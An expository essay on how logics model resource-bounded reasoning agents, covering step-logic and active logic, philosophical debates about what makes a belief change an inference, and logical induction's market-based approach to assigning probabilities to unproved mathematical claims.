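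Dudley must also predict how things will be when he gets to the track. He assumes that a fact will continue to hold unless something changes it, so he expects Nell to stay tied until he releases her. A variation on a puzzle called the Yale shooting problem shows how he combines several such assumptions. At step 0 Dudley sees that Fred is alive and that a gun is loaded, and at step 4 he sees someone shoot Fred. He applies earlier assumptions before later ones, so he first concludes that the gun was still loaded at step 4, and then that Fred is dead at step 5. Without this ordering, he could keep the assumption that Fred stays alive by supposing that the gun had become unloaded. He also records that the second conclusion depends on the first, so that if he later sees Fred alive, he can work out what went wrong.

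The solution includes no proof that Dudley will save Nell whenever possible, and its designers did not try to make him find the best plan. It also requires steps to keep pace with the world, although each step takes more computation as Dudley's beliefs multiply. If the computer falls behind, Dudley's clock could read 20 when the train has been moving for 30 units. Partly for this reason, the planner can restrict Dudley's attention to one feasible plan at a time and to the beliefs most relevant to it.

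### When silence becomes evidence

In the possible-worlds solution to the three wise men puzzle, which assumes that everyone has always finished reasoning, the men's silence eliminates worlds. Elgot-Drapkin (1991) made the timing explicit. In her version, the men sit one behind another, with a black or white card behind each. Man 3, at the back, sees the cards of the two in front of him, man 2 sees only man 1's card, and man 1 sees none. At least one card is white. After several minutes of silence, man 1 announces that his card is white.

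The logic represents man 1's own reasoning. He starts at step 1 with 16 premises, and his main conclusions, as Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues reproduce them, are these:

| Step | Man 1's conclusion |
|---|---|
| 6 | Man 3 said nothing at step 3 |
| 8 | Man 2 knows that man 3 did not know his own colour at step 2 |
| 9 | Man 2 knows that man 3 did not see two black cards |
| 11 | Man 2 knows that if my card is black, his is white |
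| 13 | Man 2 said nothing at step 10 |
| 15 | Man 2 did not see a black card in front of him |
| 17 | My card is white |

If both cards in front of man 3 had been black, he would have known this at step 1, inferred his own colour at step 2 and spoken at step 3. His silence is therefore informative at step 3 but not at step 2, when he would have been silent in any case. Man 2 has more to work out. Man 1 calculates that by step 8, man 2 knows that his own card is white if man 1's is black. If man 2 had seen a black card, he would have inferred his own colour at step 9 and spoken at step 10, so man 1 learns nothing from his silence before then.

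The argument assumes that all three men think at the same speed. If man 2 were one step slower than man 1 believes, man 1 could wrongly conclude from the silence at step 10 that his own card is white. The possible-worlds solution builds the corresponding assumption into its definition of knowledge, whereas here it is one of man 1's premises, which a designer can change.

But many of the premises state what one might expect the men to work out themselves. One states that man 2 uses modus ponens, and another that man 2 knows man 3 uses it. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues concede that a third may give man 2 too much, since he ought to be able to deduce some of it himself. It states that man 2 knows at every step that, unless both front cards are black, a black card for man 1 means a white one for him.

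Agents can also use timing when they cannot observe each other. The economist Thomas Schelling asked pairs of people to imagine dividing 100 objects into two piles, with a prize of $40,000 each if they divided them the same way. Most chose 50 and 50. Kraus and others designed an active-logic agent for such problems that searches for options that stand out, for instance because they are unique or extreme. If several do, it chooses the one that has stood out longest. The other agent may not have reasoned as far, so it is more likely to have found an option that turns up early.

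### Running another agent's reasoning

Man 1 needs a separate premise for each rule that man 2 uses. Simulative inference avoids this by having an agent run its own reasoning on the beliefs it ascribes to someone else, then ascribe the conclusions to him as well. Someone who thinks that Otto believes p, p → q and q → r can apply modus ponens twice and conclude that Otto believes r.

Even if both agents reason in the same way, the simulation can go wrong because the simulator does not know everything the other believes, or how he came to believe it. Kaplan and Schubert worked out conditions under which the simulation is still sound, in terms of the belief machine and its functions TELL and ASK. Telling the machine something it already believes must not give it new beliefs. Otherwise it would matter whether Otto heard q from someone or inferred it. If the machine accepts a series of sentences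 without giving anything up, their order must not matter, and accepting more must not remove earlier conclusions. The machine may still revise its beliefs when told something that conflicts with them, but it must end up in a state it could also have reached by accepting only compatible information.

Active-logic agents do not generally meet these conditions. Suppose I know that a man believes the brother axiom and "if my parents have two sons, I have a brother". If I simulate him with only these two beliefs, I will predict that he believes he has no brother. This prediction is wrong if he also believes that he has a brother and I do not know it. I also have to run the simulation for the right number of steps, since he may not have reached his conclusion yet.

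Goldberg and Perlis nevertheless build simulation into ALMA 2.0. Their agent, Alma, stores the beliefs she ascribes to each agent she knows of in a separate compartment. ALMA's rules run inside each compartment, so if p and p → q are in Bob's compartment at one step, q is there at the next. Compartments can also be nested, so Alma's model of Bob can contain a model of Carol.

They test this on a problem devised by Ernest Davis. Alma and Bob want to surprise Carol with a birthday present, and Alma tells Bob that she has decided to give Carol a cake. In one version, all three are near each other, and they all know it. Alma reaches these conclusions:

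- At step 8, that Carol will not be surprised.
- At step 12, that Carol believes she will not be surprised.
- At step 14, that Bob believes that Carol believes this.

While reasoning, Alma briefly contradicts herself. Before she works out that Carol is nearby, she assumes by default that Carol did not hear. One step later she infers that Carol did hear and has to resolve the conflict. In another version, only Alma and Carol know that Carol is nearby. Alma and the simulated Carol again conclude that there will be no surprise, but the simulated Bob cannot reach that conclusion.

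Goldberg and Perlis call the conclusion at step 8 external because Alma reaches it outside her model of Carol, and they call the conclusion inside Carol's compartment internal. Alma's program produces both, and the internal conclusion is only as reliable as her model. That model assumes, for example, that agents believe whatever they hear and that the premises of the story are common knowledge.

The simulation also doesn't give Alma the step at which Carol knows each thing. The wise man has premises that give this for man 2, so he can work out when man 2 ought to speak. In Alma's case, beliefs enter Carol's compartment at the steps when Alma simulates them. If the real Carol runs the same program, she may well know before step 12 that there will be no surprise. To treat Carol's silence as evidence, Alma would have to allow for her own delay in simulating Carol.

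### Running programs and growing belief sets

Versions of these logics have run on computers since the 1980s. RABIT is loosely based on active logic and has separate short-term and long-term memories. It works with knowledge bases of tens of thousands of concepts and beliefs. Anderson and colleagues report "significant practical success" with ALMA.

The worked examples are much smaller. The wise man needs 17 steps and Alma 14, and Dudley's plan contains three main actions. One reason for caution about larger problems is how quickly beliefs can accumulate. The simplest practical agent that Anderson and colleagues describe has rules for the clock, contradictions, inheritance, modus ponens and noting what it believed one step earlier. If it applies the last rule to every belief at every step, as the rule allows, each inherited belief also produces a new one, so the total doubles at each step.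 An agent that started with 10 beliefs would have more than 10 million after 20 steps, even if it learned nothing about the world.

Agents that search for options that stand out face a similar problem. They first look for an object with a property that no other object has, then for one with a unique pair of properties, then a unique triple. With 10 basic properties and their negations, there are 20 candidates at the first step, up to 210 at the second and up to 1,350 at the third.

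Implementations therefore need ways to forget beliefs or choose which inferences to draw. At the time of Anderson and colleagues' paper, programs moved beliefs older than some arbitrary threshold to a log file that they could search later. Brody, Austin and colleagues, in *Using Neural Networks to Control Glut in the Active Logic Machine*, turn to neural networks to manage the large number of inferences. Brody and Perlis reduce that number by having the agent complete only one thought at a time. These measures weaken the guarantees further, because an agent that skips inferences may miss a contradiction or the step at which someone else should have spoken.

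The designers' test of success is a story about an agent called Agenta, who has arranged to paint a barn with her friend Sue. On her way to buy paint, Agenta finds a bridge closed and takes a detour. She sees a sign that the shops where Sue is going for a ladder are shut, and works out that Sue will probably be hours late. Back at the barn, she finds a ladder and a note from Sue, and has to explain how both got there. To follow the story, an agent must plan under time pressure, recover from mistaken assumptions and reason about what Sue knows by now. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues had handled most of these abilities separately, but they thought an agent able to combine them was still years away.

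## When is an inference the agent's own?

The reply that critics of epistemic logic will find hardest to answer comes from Halpern and colleagues, who count an agent as knowing a sentence if its algorithm outputs "Yes" for that sentence. They claim that step-logic, the critics' alternative, is a special case of their framework. If they are right, defenders of externally ascribed knowledge can already describe the agents that supposedly do their own reasoning, so it is unclear what more the critics want.

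### Step-logic as a special case

Halpern and colleagues give the argument briefly, and Otto's case illustrates it. In their framework, a run assigns a complete state of the system to each moment, including each agent's algorithm and data. Otto's data can be the sentences he has deduced so far: his three premises in round 1, with q added in round 2 and r in round 3. His algorithm only has to look up a sentence in the data and answer "Yes" if it is there. Otto then knows r in round 3 but not in round 2, just as in step-logic.

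Halpern and colleagues describe a set that only grows. This does not fit the agent of SL₇, the most developed step-logic, which drops its clock reading at every step and may drop contradictory beliefs. But nothing in the definition of a run requires data to accumulate, so the modeller can replace Otto's beliefs in each round with whatever step-logic's inference function, INF, returns. INF may depend on the agent's whole history, which can also be part of the data because it is finite at every step. With these changes, the claim is correct, even for agents with contradictory beliefs. When the man in the brother problem believes both B and ¬B, his algorithm answers "Yes" to both. That makes the algorithm unsound, which the framework allows, since "agents do make mistakes".

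But in this version the algorithm only looks things up. The inferring takes place in the change from one round's data to the next, and the definition of algorithmic knowledge puts no condition on that change. It also allows a run in which Otto acquires r in round 2 and never acquires q. The framework includes step-logic as a special case, much as the definition of a number sequence includes the primes without explaining why 7 comes after 5. In SL₇, the seven rules do explain why q comes after p and p → q.

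The claim therefore shows that an external framework can describe the critics' agents. It would refute the critics only if an agent that outsiders can describe completely could not do its own reasoning.

### A complete description from outside

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis wanted complete outside descriptions of their agents. Each of the eight step-logics they planned pairs an agent theory with a meta-theory about that agent. Every meta-theory is an ordinary first-order theory and is consistent even where the agent contradicts itself. In a meta-theory, K(i, α) means that the agent has the sentence α at step i, and the meta-theory must prove K(i, α) exactly when this is true.

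That requirement does not guarantee that the meta-theory can prove that the agent lacks a sentence. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis therefore call a meta-theory analytically complete if, for every positive step i and every sentence α in the agent's language, it proves either K(i, α) or ¬K(i, α). For example, if an agent works only with tautologies and receives p₀ → (p₀ → p₀) at step 3, its meta-theory proves that the agent does not have this sentence at step 2 and does have it at step 3.

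They proved analytic completeness only for this simplest pair, through a long series of lemmas, and did not study the meta-theory of SL₇ in any detail. But the rules of SL₇ leave the agent no choice, so an observer who knows all its observations in advance can work out its beliefs at step n by applying the rules n times.

Such a description does not take the reasoning away from the agent, any more than equations for a planet's orbit stop the planet from moving. The difference lies in whether the agent's own language and workings contain what the description contains. Consider the fact that Otto did not have q at step 1:

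- The meta-theory has ¬K(1, q) as a theorem, which an observer can prove before Otto starts.
- In Halpern and colleagues' framework, an agent always implicitly knows whether it has algorithmic knowledge of a sentence, because its algorithm and data are part of its state. Otto therefore implicitly knows in round 1 that he lacks q.
- In SL₇, ¬K(1, q) is one of Otto's own beliefs from step 2 onwards.

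Otto's rules can act only on the belief. With a suitable axiom, he could use it as a premise, as the man in Moore's example does when he concludes that he has no brother. Otto also has far fewer sentences about his own ignorance than the meta-theory has, since he notes his ignorance only of sentences that occur within his beliefs. The observer's task is to determine what the agent has concluded, and the agent's task is to reason about it. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis treat these as related problems that researchers can tackle "somewhat independently".

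Miller and Perlis (1993), in *Presentations and This and That*, draw the same contrast for changes of mind. Logicians usually describe a retraction as a relation between two theories, where the one with more axioms lacks a theorem that the other has. Only the meta-theory expresses that relation. Miller and Perlis instead use step-logic to build an agent that can reason about its own change of mind. In their example, Sally tells the agent that a man has broken his leg and that his wife now has to do everything for him. The agent assumes she means its friend John, who is not married. At step 3 it notes the contradiction, and at step 4 Sally tells it that it has the wrong man. At step 7 she adds that the man with the broken leg is also called John. By step 9 the agent has replaced the ambiguous name with two new terms, which mean roughly "the one I called John before step 2" and "the one I mistook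 for him".

Both terms refer to the agent's own past use of words, so the agent could not form them if only an observer had the record of that use. However, Sally told the agent that it had made a mistake and that the two men shared a name, so it did not work everything out itself.

### Readable structures that also cause behaviour

Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, describes an assumption that most AI researchers of the time shared, which he calls the knowledge representation hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, any mechanical process that behaves intelligently contains structures that meet two conditions. Outside observers naturally read them as stating what the process knows, and they play a "formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that displays this knowledge, regardless of how anyone interprets them. "Formal" means that the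 process reacts only to the structures' shapes. For example, if a program knows that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, some part of it represents that fact, and that part leads it to answer questions about dinosaurs' habitats as it does.

We can apply the two conditions to the models in earlier sections. In an awareness logic, the modeller may list r among the sentences Otto is aware of. An observer can read the entry, but it does not cause anything. Rosenschein's wet-ground circuit has a bit that means "the ground is wet" and affects what happens next. But no separate part of the circuit encodes the rule that rain makes the ground wet, although the circuit behaves as if one did. Otto meets both conditions in step-logic, because an observer can read his sentence p → q, and he never reaches q if we remove it.

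A machine that fails the test may still know something. Smith saw no reason to believe that knowledge has to take this form, and was sceptical that one could build a knower this way. The test is still useful, because it rules out lists that exist only for the modeller's benefit.

It covers the demands for state and cause but not the demand for self-reference. Smith points out that a process may be built out of representations and still be unable to inspect them. He calls the ability to do so reflection, and it requires a system to have a description of itself that is connected to its workings. Smith designed a programming language, 3-LISP, in which a program can obtain a description of its own computation at any point, change the description and resume from the changed state. SL₇ provides only part of this ability. Its rules produce accurate records of the time and of the agent's ignorance,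 and the agent's later conclusions depend on those records, but the agent cannot change the rules.

Smith ran a partly reflective language on a PDP-10 computer and noted that this did not make the PDP-10 reflective. Similarly, when Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis ran the brother problem in PROLOG, the PROLOG system carried out the step-logic's rules but had no beliefs about brothers. The simulated man was the one who believed that he had not known of a brother a moment earlier. Smith admitted that nobody yet had a good theory of how to distinguish an abstract machine from another that implements it.

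### Why another premise does not perform a step

An agent needs rules as well as sentences, and a puzzle from 1895 explains why. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two premises from a proof in Euclid:

- **A:** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise does not yet accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other, and he challenges Achilles to force him to accept it by logic. Achilles asks him to grant C: "If A and B are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes it down. But someone could accept all three premises without seeing that Z follows from them, so Achilles needs D: "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true." Some months later, Achilles has nearly filled his notebook, and the Tortoise expects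 several million more entries.

Inferring a conclusion from premises is something a reasoner does, and adding a premise only gives the reasoner more to infer from. The closure axiom, "if Kp and K(p → q), then Kq", is a premise that the modeller accepts. To get Kq from it, she has to apply modus ponens, so the modeller, not Otto, makes the inference.

Giving Otto the principle as a sentence does not help. Suppose we delete both versions of modus ponens from SL₇ and give him three sentences: p, p → q, and "if p and p → q, then q". He inherits all three from each step to the next. Because q occurs in them, he also notes at every step that he did not have q a step earlier. He never acquires q, and longer conditionals of the Tortoise's kind would only give him more to inherit. If we put modus ponens back, he has q at the next step, even without the extra conditional.

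The regress limits how far designers can turn rules into beliefs, because at least one rule must always work without being a premise. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis preferred the brother axiom to a special rule, but even that axiom produces a conclusion only because quantified modus ponens acts on it. Halpern and colleagues avoid a similar regress by making the algorithm part of the agent's state, since an agent that had to compute which algorithm to use would need another algorithm to do so.

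### Taking premises to support a conclusion

Carroll's puzzle leaves open whether every rule that changes an agent's beliefs makes it infer something. Philosophers approach this question by separating implication from reasoning, a distinction associated with Gilbert Harman's book *Change in View* (1986). Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, cites Harman for the difference between an argument, which is a set of propositions, and an inference, which is "a movement of thought". Propositions can imply another proposition whether or not anyone thinks about them. Reasoning changes what someone believes, and it can remove beliefs as well as add them. The sentences p and p → q imply that Otto's sister is staying. If he then sees her drive off for good, he may sensibly decide that one of the two is false. The implication still holds, but it does not determine which belief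 he should give up.

One belief can also cause another without any inference. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. He did not infer this from his belief about Aline. The indirect route between the two beliefs might explain why this is not inference, so Boghossian adds a case with a direct route. A habitual depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" always goes on to think "Yet there is so much suffering in the world", but he has not inferred the second thought from the first.

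Boghossian thinks the thinker in such cases lacks a certain attitude to the premises. Under his **taking condition**, a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. He argues that this also explains how deductive and inductive inference differ. A mathematician would be troubled to learn that an inference was not deductively valid, but a scientist need not be, because they take their premises to support their conclusions in different ways.

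A formal version of the depressive could meet all four demands without inferring anything. A designer can write an INF that adds the sentence about suffering whenever the agent believes the sentence about fun. The agent would have a finite stock of sentences, and a rule acting on that stock would produce the new belief one step later. If the sentence about suffering already occurred within one of its beliefs, the agent could even note that it had not believed that sentence a step earlier. The demand for cause therefore needs to specify which rules count.

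Allowing only logically sound rules would exclude the depressive but still permit inferences that no one could make. Boghossian's example is someone who claims to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, without knowing the proof. The axioms imply the theorem, but no ordinary person could take them to support it without going through the proof. Anderson and colleagues' standard for active logic also permits leaps to remote consequences.

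### The regress objection

Boghossian's difficulty is to say what taking is. If it is a belief that the premises justify the conclusion, anyone who reasons needs a concept of justification. Luke, a child playing hide-and-seek, sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, though he may have no such concept. A simpler belief, "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion", is the Tortoise's C again. If it is a further premise, the regress starts. If it is a background belief, we need to explain how it differs from a premise. That requires knowing what it is to base a conclusion on something, which is what we wanted to explain.

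Perhaps taking premises to support a conclusion consists in following a rule of inference. Suppose a woman has a rule to immediately answer any email that needs a reply. To follow the rule, rather than merely happen to comply with it, she seems to need to understand what it requires, recognise that such an email has arrived and conclude that she must answer. But drawing that conclusion is an inference. If every inference requires following a rule, and following a rule requires an inference, nobody can make a first inference.

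McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, raise a related problem about justification. A detective infers from the fingerprints on a weapon that the butler did it. If she must first believe that the fingerprints support this conclusion, she needs grounds for that belief too. The obvious grounds are a general principle about fingerprints, but applying the principle to the butler is another inference, for which the taking condition requires another such belief.

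In 2012 Boghossian rejected two accounts of following a rule. On the first, following a rule is just being disposed to act in accordance with it. He objects that a rule is supposed to explain why someone has the disposition, and a disposition cannot explain itself. On the second, an automatic process that the thinker is unaware of stores and applies the rule. He accepts that this may describe quick, involuntary thinking, but denies that it describes reasoning in which a person knows, or could come to know, why she is moving from one belief to another.

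By 2018 he had come to think that the regress could be stopped. A thinker may first take premises to support a conclusion through an intuition, a vivid impression that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion must be true. To explain how the taking then produces the conclusion, he compares it to a tennis player's intention to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. The intention controls her stroke without her making any inference while playing. In quick everyday reasoning the taking is tacit, like the rules for operating a phone, which a practised user no longer rehearses.

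The tennis player example also supports Boghossian's opponents. If a standing intention can produce the right stroke without a further inference, a built-in modus ponens rule can produce q from p and p → q without one too. Boghossian therefore needs another reason to say that the tennis player is guided and the rule-driven agent is not. His reason is that inferring is an action that a thinker controls and that we can hold her responsible for.

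### Accounts without the taking condition

Several philosophers would give up the taking condition. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that automatic processes could not satisfy it, and concludes that we should drop it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. *Inference and the taking condition* (2018) keeps the condition but treats taking as an aspect of believing, so the thinker does not have to acquire and then apply a separate belief.

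Others propose a replacement. Hilary Kornblith, whose view Boghossian discusses, counts any transition between representations as reasoning if it depends on their content. One of Kornblith's examples is the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. Once it learns that a particular animal is harmless, it stops pretending around that animal. Boghossian replies that the depressive's thoughts depend on content too.

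John Broome holds that reasoning is applying a rule to the contents of one's attitudes. Broome (2012) sets the taking condition aside partly because it fits practical reasoning badly. Someone who intends an end may go on to intend the means, but her taking one proposition to support another is not what makes this reasoning.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Inferential Transitions* (2017) comes closest to the view of step-logic's designers. It describes inference as, at its core, a transition between sentence-like mental representations, guided by rules built into the architecture of the thinker's mind. It argues that making such a transition is enough for the thinker to implicitly take the premises to support the conclusion. *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-theoretic Semantics* (2026) likewise describes agents by the inference rules available to them, though an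 agent may have a rule available without having used it.

Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, denies that simple robots can reason, because they have no attitudes towards propositions about other propositions. They therefore cannot ask whether two propositions are consistent and let the answer guide what they believe. The agent of SL₇ has some of this ability. Its belief Contra({B, ¬B}, i) is about two sentences and causes it to stop inheriting either of them. But the agent never asks whether the sentences are consistent, since a rule produces this belief whenever a contradiction appears. The agent's language also has no word for support.

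The accounts therefore give different verdicts on an agent that meets the four demands:

| Account | What makes a change of belief an inference | Do the four demands suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Kornblith | It depends on the content of representations | If the rules respond to content |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | Built-in rules guide it | If the rules are built-in rules of inference |
| Broome | The thinker applies a rule to contents | If running a rule counts as applying it |
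| Pettit | The thinker can ask how propositions are related and act on the answer | No, though self-reference helps |
| Boghossian | The thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and concludes for that reason | No |

Several of these accounts also seem not to require self-reference. Luke can work out where Drew is hiding without recording what he had not concluded a moment ago. The tautology-proving agent applies modus ponens to its own stock of sentences, although it cannot mention steps at all, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's description of inference fits this agent well. Dudley and the man in Moore's example need self-reference because they have the additional task of reasoning about their own reasoning.

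A different test gives self-reference a larger role. In *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, Hlobil argues that it is either impossible or seriously irrational for someone to infer from her horoscope that she will pass an exam while judging that horoscopes are no evidence about exams. McHugh and Way think we can explain why this is odd without the taking condition. It may be enough that nobody who infers q from p also takes p *not* to support q.

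SL₇ meets this weaker condition trivially, because its agent has no opinions about support. An active-logic agent that can quote its own sentences could believe "my horoscope does not support the claim that I will pass". If it also believed the horoscope and "if the horoscope is right, I will pass", it would still infer by modus ponens that it will pass. A designer could add a rule that suspends any inference the agent judges to be bad. The agent's opinion of its reasoning would then affect that reasoning. The demand for self-reference, as it stands, does not require this.

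Boghossian's own standard for inference has three parts: a person's premises become the basis of her conclusion, we can assess that basis as good or bad, and we can hold her responsible for how well she reasoned. Active logic can provide much of the first two. In the version that stores derivations, an agent that concludes from its being Sunday that the bank is shut has a record of the basis for its belief, which others can assess.

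He also requires an aim, because a thinker who infers is trying to find out what else she has reason to believe. The agent of SL₇ simply applies every rule at every step. The agent in Estrup's 2025 dissertation comes closer to meeting this requirement, because she works through a task with a strategy she has chosen. So does Brody and Perlis's agent, which draws an inference only after choosing it.

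Boghossian excludes machines from inference in his sense because we do not hold them responsible for their reasoning, and at most blame their designers, builders or users. No further rule or record in a step-logic would by itself change this. But the critics of epistemic logic wanted to know only why an agent has q at one step when it did not have it at the step before. If a modus ponens rule in the agent has acted on p and p → q, that explains it, whether or not anyone would blame the agent for a mistake.

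## Who does the deducing when an agent assigns probabilities to mathematical claims?

At any given step, a step-logic agent either has a sentence or lacks it. But someone who has not proved a mathematical claim usually has some view of how likely it is, and may have to act on that view. Probability theory is the standard account of such intermediate beliefs, and it has its own version of logical omniscience.

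### Coherence as a form of omniscience

An agent's probabilities are coherent if no series of bets at the corresponding odds would lose money in every possible state of the world. Philosophers call such a series a Dutch book. Suppose Zoe gives some theorem of arithmetic a probability of 0.9. She should then be willing to sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the theorem is true. Theorems are true in every possible state of the world, so she is certain to lose 10 cents, and she would face a sure loss at any probability other than 1.

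A coherent agent must therefore be certain of every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A coherent agent must assign this claim probability 1 if it is true, just as she does for 1 + 1 = 2, and probability 0 if it is false. Like the clause for K, the theory defines what the agent believes but doesn't compute it, so someone else has to work out the digit.

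Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls the requirement of logical omniscience absurd. He thinks not knowing the smallest prime above one million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes are in the Library of Congress. The requirement also distorts the Bayesian account of science. In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for over half a century. If Einstein was already certain of the oddity, it could not raise his confidence in anything. On Garber's account, Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that his theory entailed the oddity. A coherent agent would have known this on first considering the theory.

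Garber's remedy is to treat "the theory entails the oddity" as a simple sentence in a small language made for the problem at hand. Some assignments of truth values to that language's simple sentences make this one false, so a coherent agent can be unsure of it. Suppose Einstein gives his theory a probability of 0.2 and thinks it has an 80% chance of entailing the oddity if true and a 20% chance if false. When he learns of the entailment, his probability for the theory rises to 0.5. Garber adds a condition that makes the agent respect modus ponens for such sentences, and proves that the agent can still be unsure of nearly all of them. But Garber's agent learns of an entailment as it would learn of an observation, and the model leaves out the work of deriving it.

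In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed relaxing coherence until the agent has proved the implication in question. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this leaves open what the agent's probabilities should be before then. The same gap affects programs that act on proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate in return. FairBot only checks whether it can find the proof within its budget, so it cannot use a statement that is merely likely. The paper presents logical induction as one way to fill the gap.

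### A feed of theorems and a market in beliefs

A logical inductor is an agent that revises its probabilities every day. In the version that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, its beliefs on any day are a finite list of sentences with a probability for each. They illustrate the reason for the list with a long sentence of the form "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even", where most people have to count the ones before they know whether it is true. Listing the beliefs separates what an agent already believes from what it could work out with more computing.

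The agent gets theorems, without their proofs, from a deductive process, a computable procedure that yields a finite set of sentences each day. The set can grow but never shrinks. For example, the set for day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database.

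The agent's probability for a sentence is also the price at which it must buy or sell shares that pay $1 if the sentence is true. A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given all prices up to and including that day's. Its trades must depend continuously on the prices, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price crosses a threshold. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

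A trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not, considering every value its shares could have that is consistent with the theorems deduced so far. Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the deductive process has yielded the sentence, every share is worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. The most the trader could have lost is what it spent before then.

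The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the agent. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, describes the criterion as a weakening of the rule against Dutch books. Zoe can lose money to anyone who knows a theorem that she does not. A logical inductor only has to withstand strategies that a program can produce quickly, and it may still lose a limited amount to them.

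Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any deductive process, some algorithm meets the criterion. On day n, their algorithm takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders and combines them into one, giving less weight to those further down the list. It runs each trader under budgets of various sizes and stops a trader that could have used up its budget, given the theorems so far. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true. These gains total at most $1 over all days. If any single trader could gain without limit, the combined trader could too, so no single trader can.

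### Betting on distant digits of π

A program can compute the first n digits of π quickly enough to use them on day n, so Garrabrant and colleagues choose digits much further out. Their nth sentence states that digit number Ack(n, n) of π is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. When n is 4, Ack(n, n) is already too large to write out in full. The sentence itself stays short, and the deductive process will eventually prove or disprove it, but long after day n.

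If the agent always prices the newest of these sentences at 5 cents, a trader can buy one share, wait until the deductive process settles that sentence, and then buy a share in the newest one. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, 1,000 shares cost $50 and pay out about $100. If the price is always 20 cents, a trader can sell 1,000 shares for $200 and pay out about $100. Either trader could continue forever, so the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach 10 cents. This assumes that no efficient strategy can pick out digits that are 7s more or less often than one time in ten.

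The price of a particular sentence may then stay near 10 cents for a very long time. Once the deductive process proves what the digit is, the price moves towards $1 or $0, though not necessarily at once. A new theorem changes what the traders' shares are worth, and therefore how much each trader can still afford to bet. The agent sets its next prices in response, so the algorithm does not simply copy theorems into the agent's beliefs.

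### Belief before proof

The agent can find no useful pattern in the digits of π, but where there is a pattern, it can become confident of theorems long before anyone proves them. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The nth sentence states that the program outputs one of these values on input n. Each sentence is easy to write down, and running the program on input n would prove it, but the run might not finish until long after day n.

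Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the agent's probability for the nth sentence on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for any series of theorems that a program can list efficiently. If the agent's price for these theorems kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect at least 5 cents of profit. The agent also learns to give the three possible outputs, 0, 1 and 2, probabilities that add up to about 1 before it can tell which output is correct.

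On day n, the agent is confident in the nth sentence because earlier sentences of the same kind turned out to be true. Neither the agent nor the deductive process needs to have deduced it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked Srinivasa Ramanujan's claims. Ramanujan often gave no proofs, but after verifying enough of his claims, Hardy could trust the next one.

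The general claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input has no proof, so the agent's probability for it settles below 1. No computable method could both become fully coherent in the limit and grow certain of every true general claim as confirming examples accumulate. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) studies the limits of computable inductive logics. A logical inductor becomes coherent in the limit, where it gives every theorem probability 1. Like the agent that proves tautologies step by step, it approaches omniscience but is not omniscient on any particular day.

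### Knowing its own probabilities

If the underlying theory can describe computer programs, some of its sentences describe the agent's own algorithm. For example, the nth sentence in a series might be "on day n, the agent's probability for φ is above 0.7". If the probability is in fact 0.75 every day, then for large n the agent will be nearly certain on day n that the nth sentence is true. If the probability is 0.65 every day, the agent will be nearly certain that the sentence is false. The result allows a margin of error around 0.7, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

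This self-knowledge covers the logical inductor's beliefs on the same day, whereas a step-logic agent learns what it believed only one step later. The inductor avoids the delay because its algorithm searches for all of a day's prices together, including the prices of sentences about those prices, and an approximate solution is enough.

A solution exists even for a sentence such as "on day n, the agent's probability for this sentence is below 0.8". At 60 cents the sentence would be true and its shares worth $1, so traders would buy, while at 90 cents it would be false, so they would sell. Because their trades change continuously with the price, they do neither at some price in between. The agent's probability for such sentences approaches 0.8 so closely that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of 0.8 it is on.

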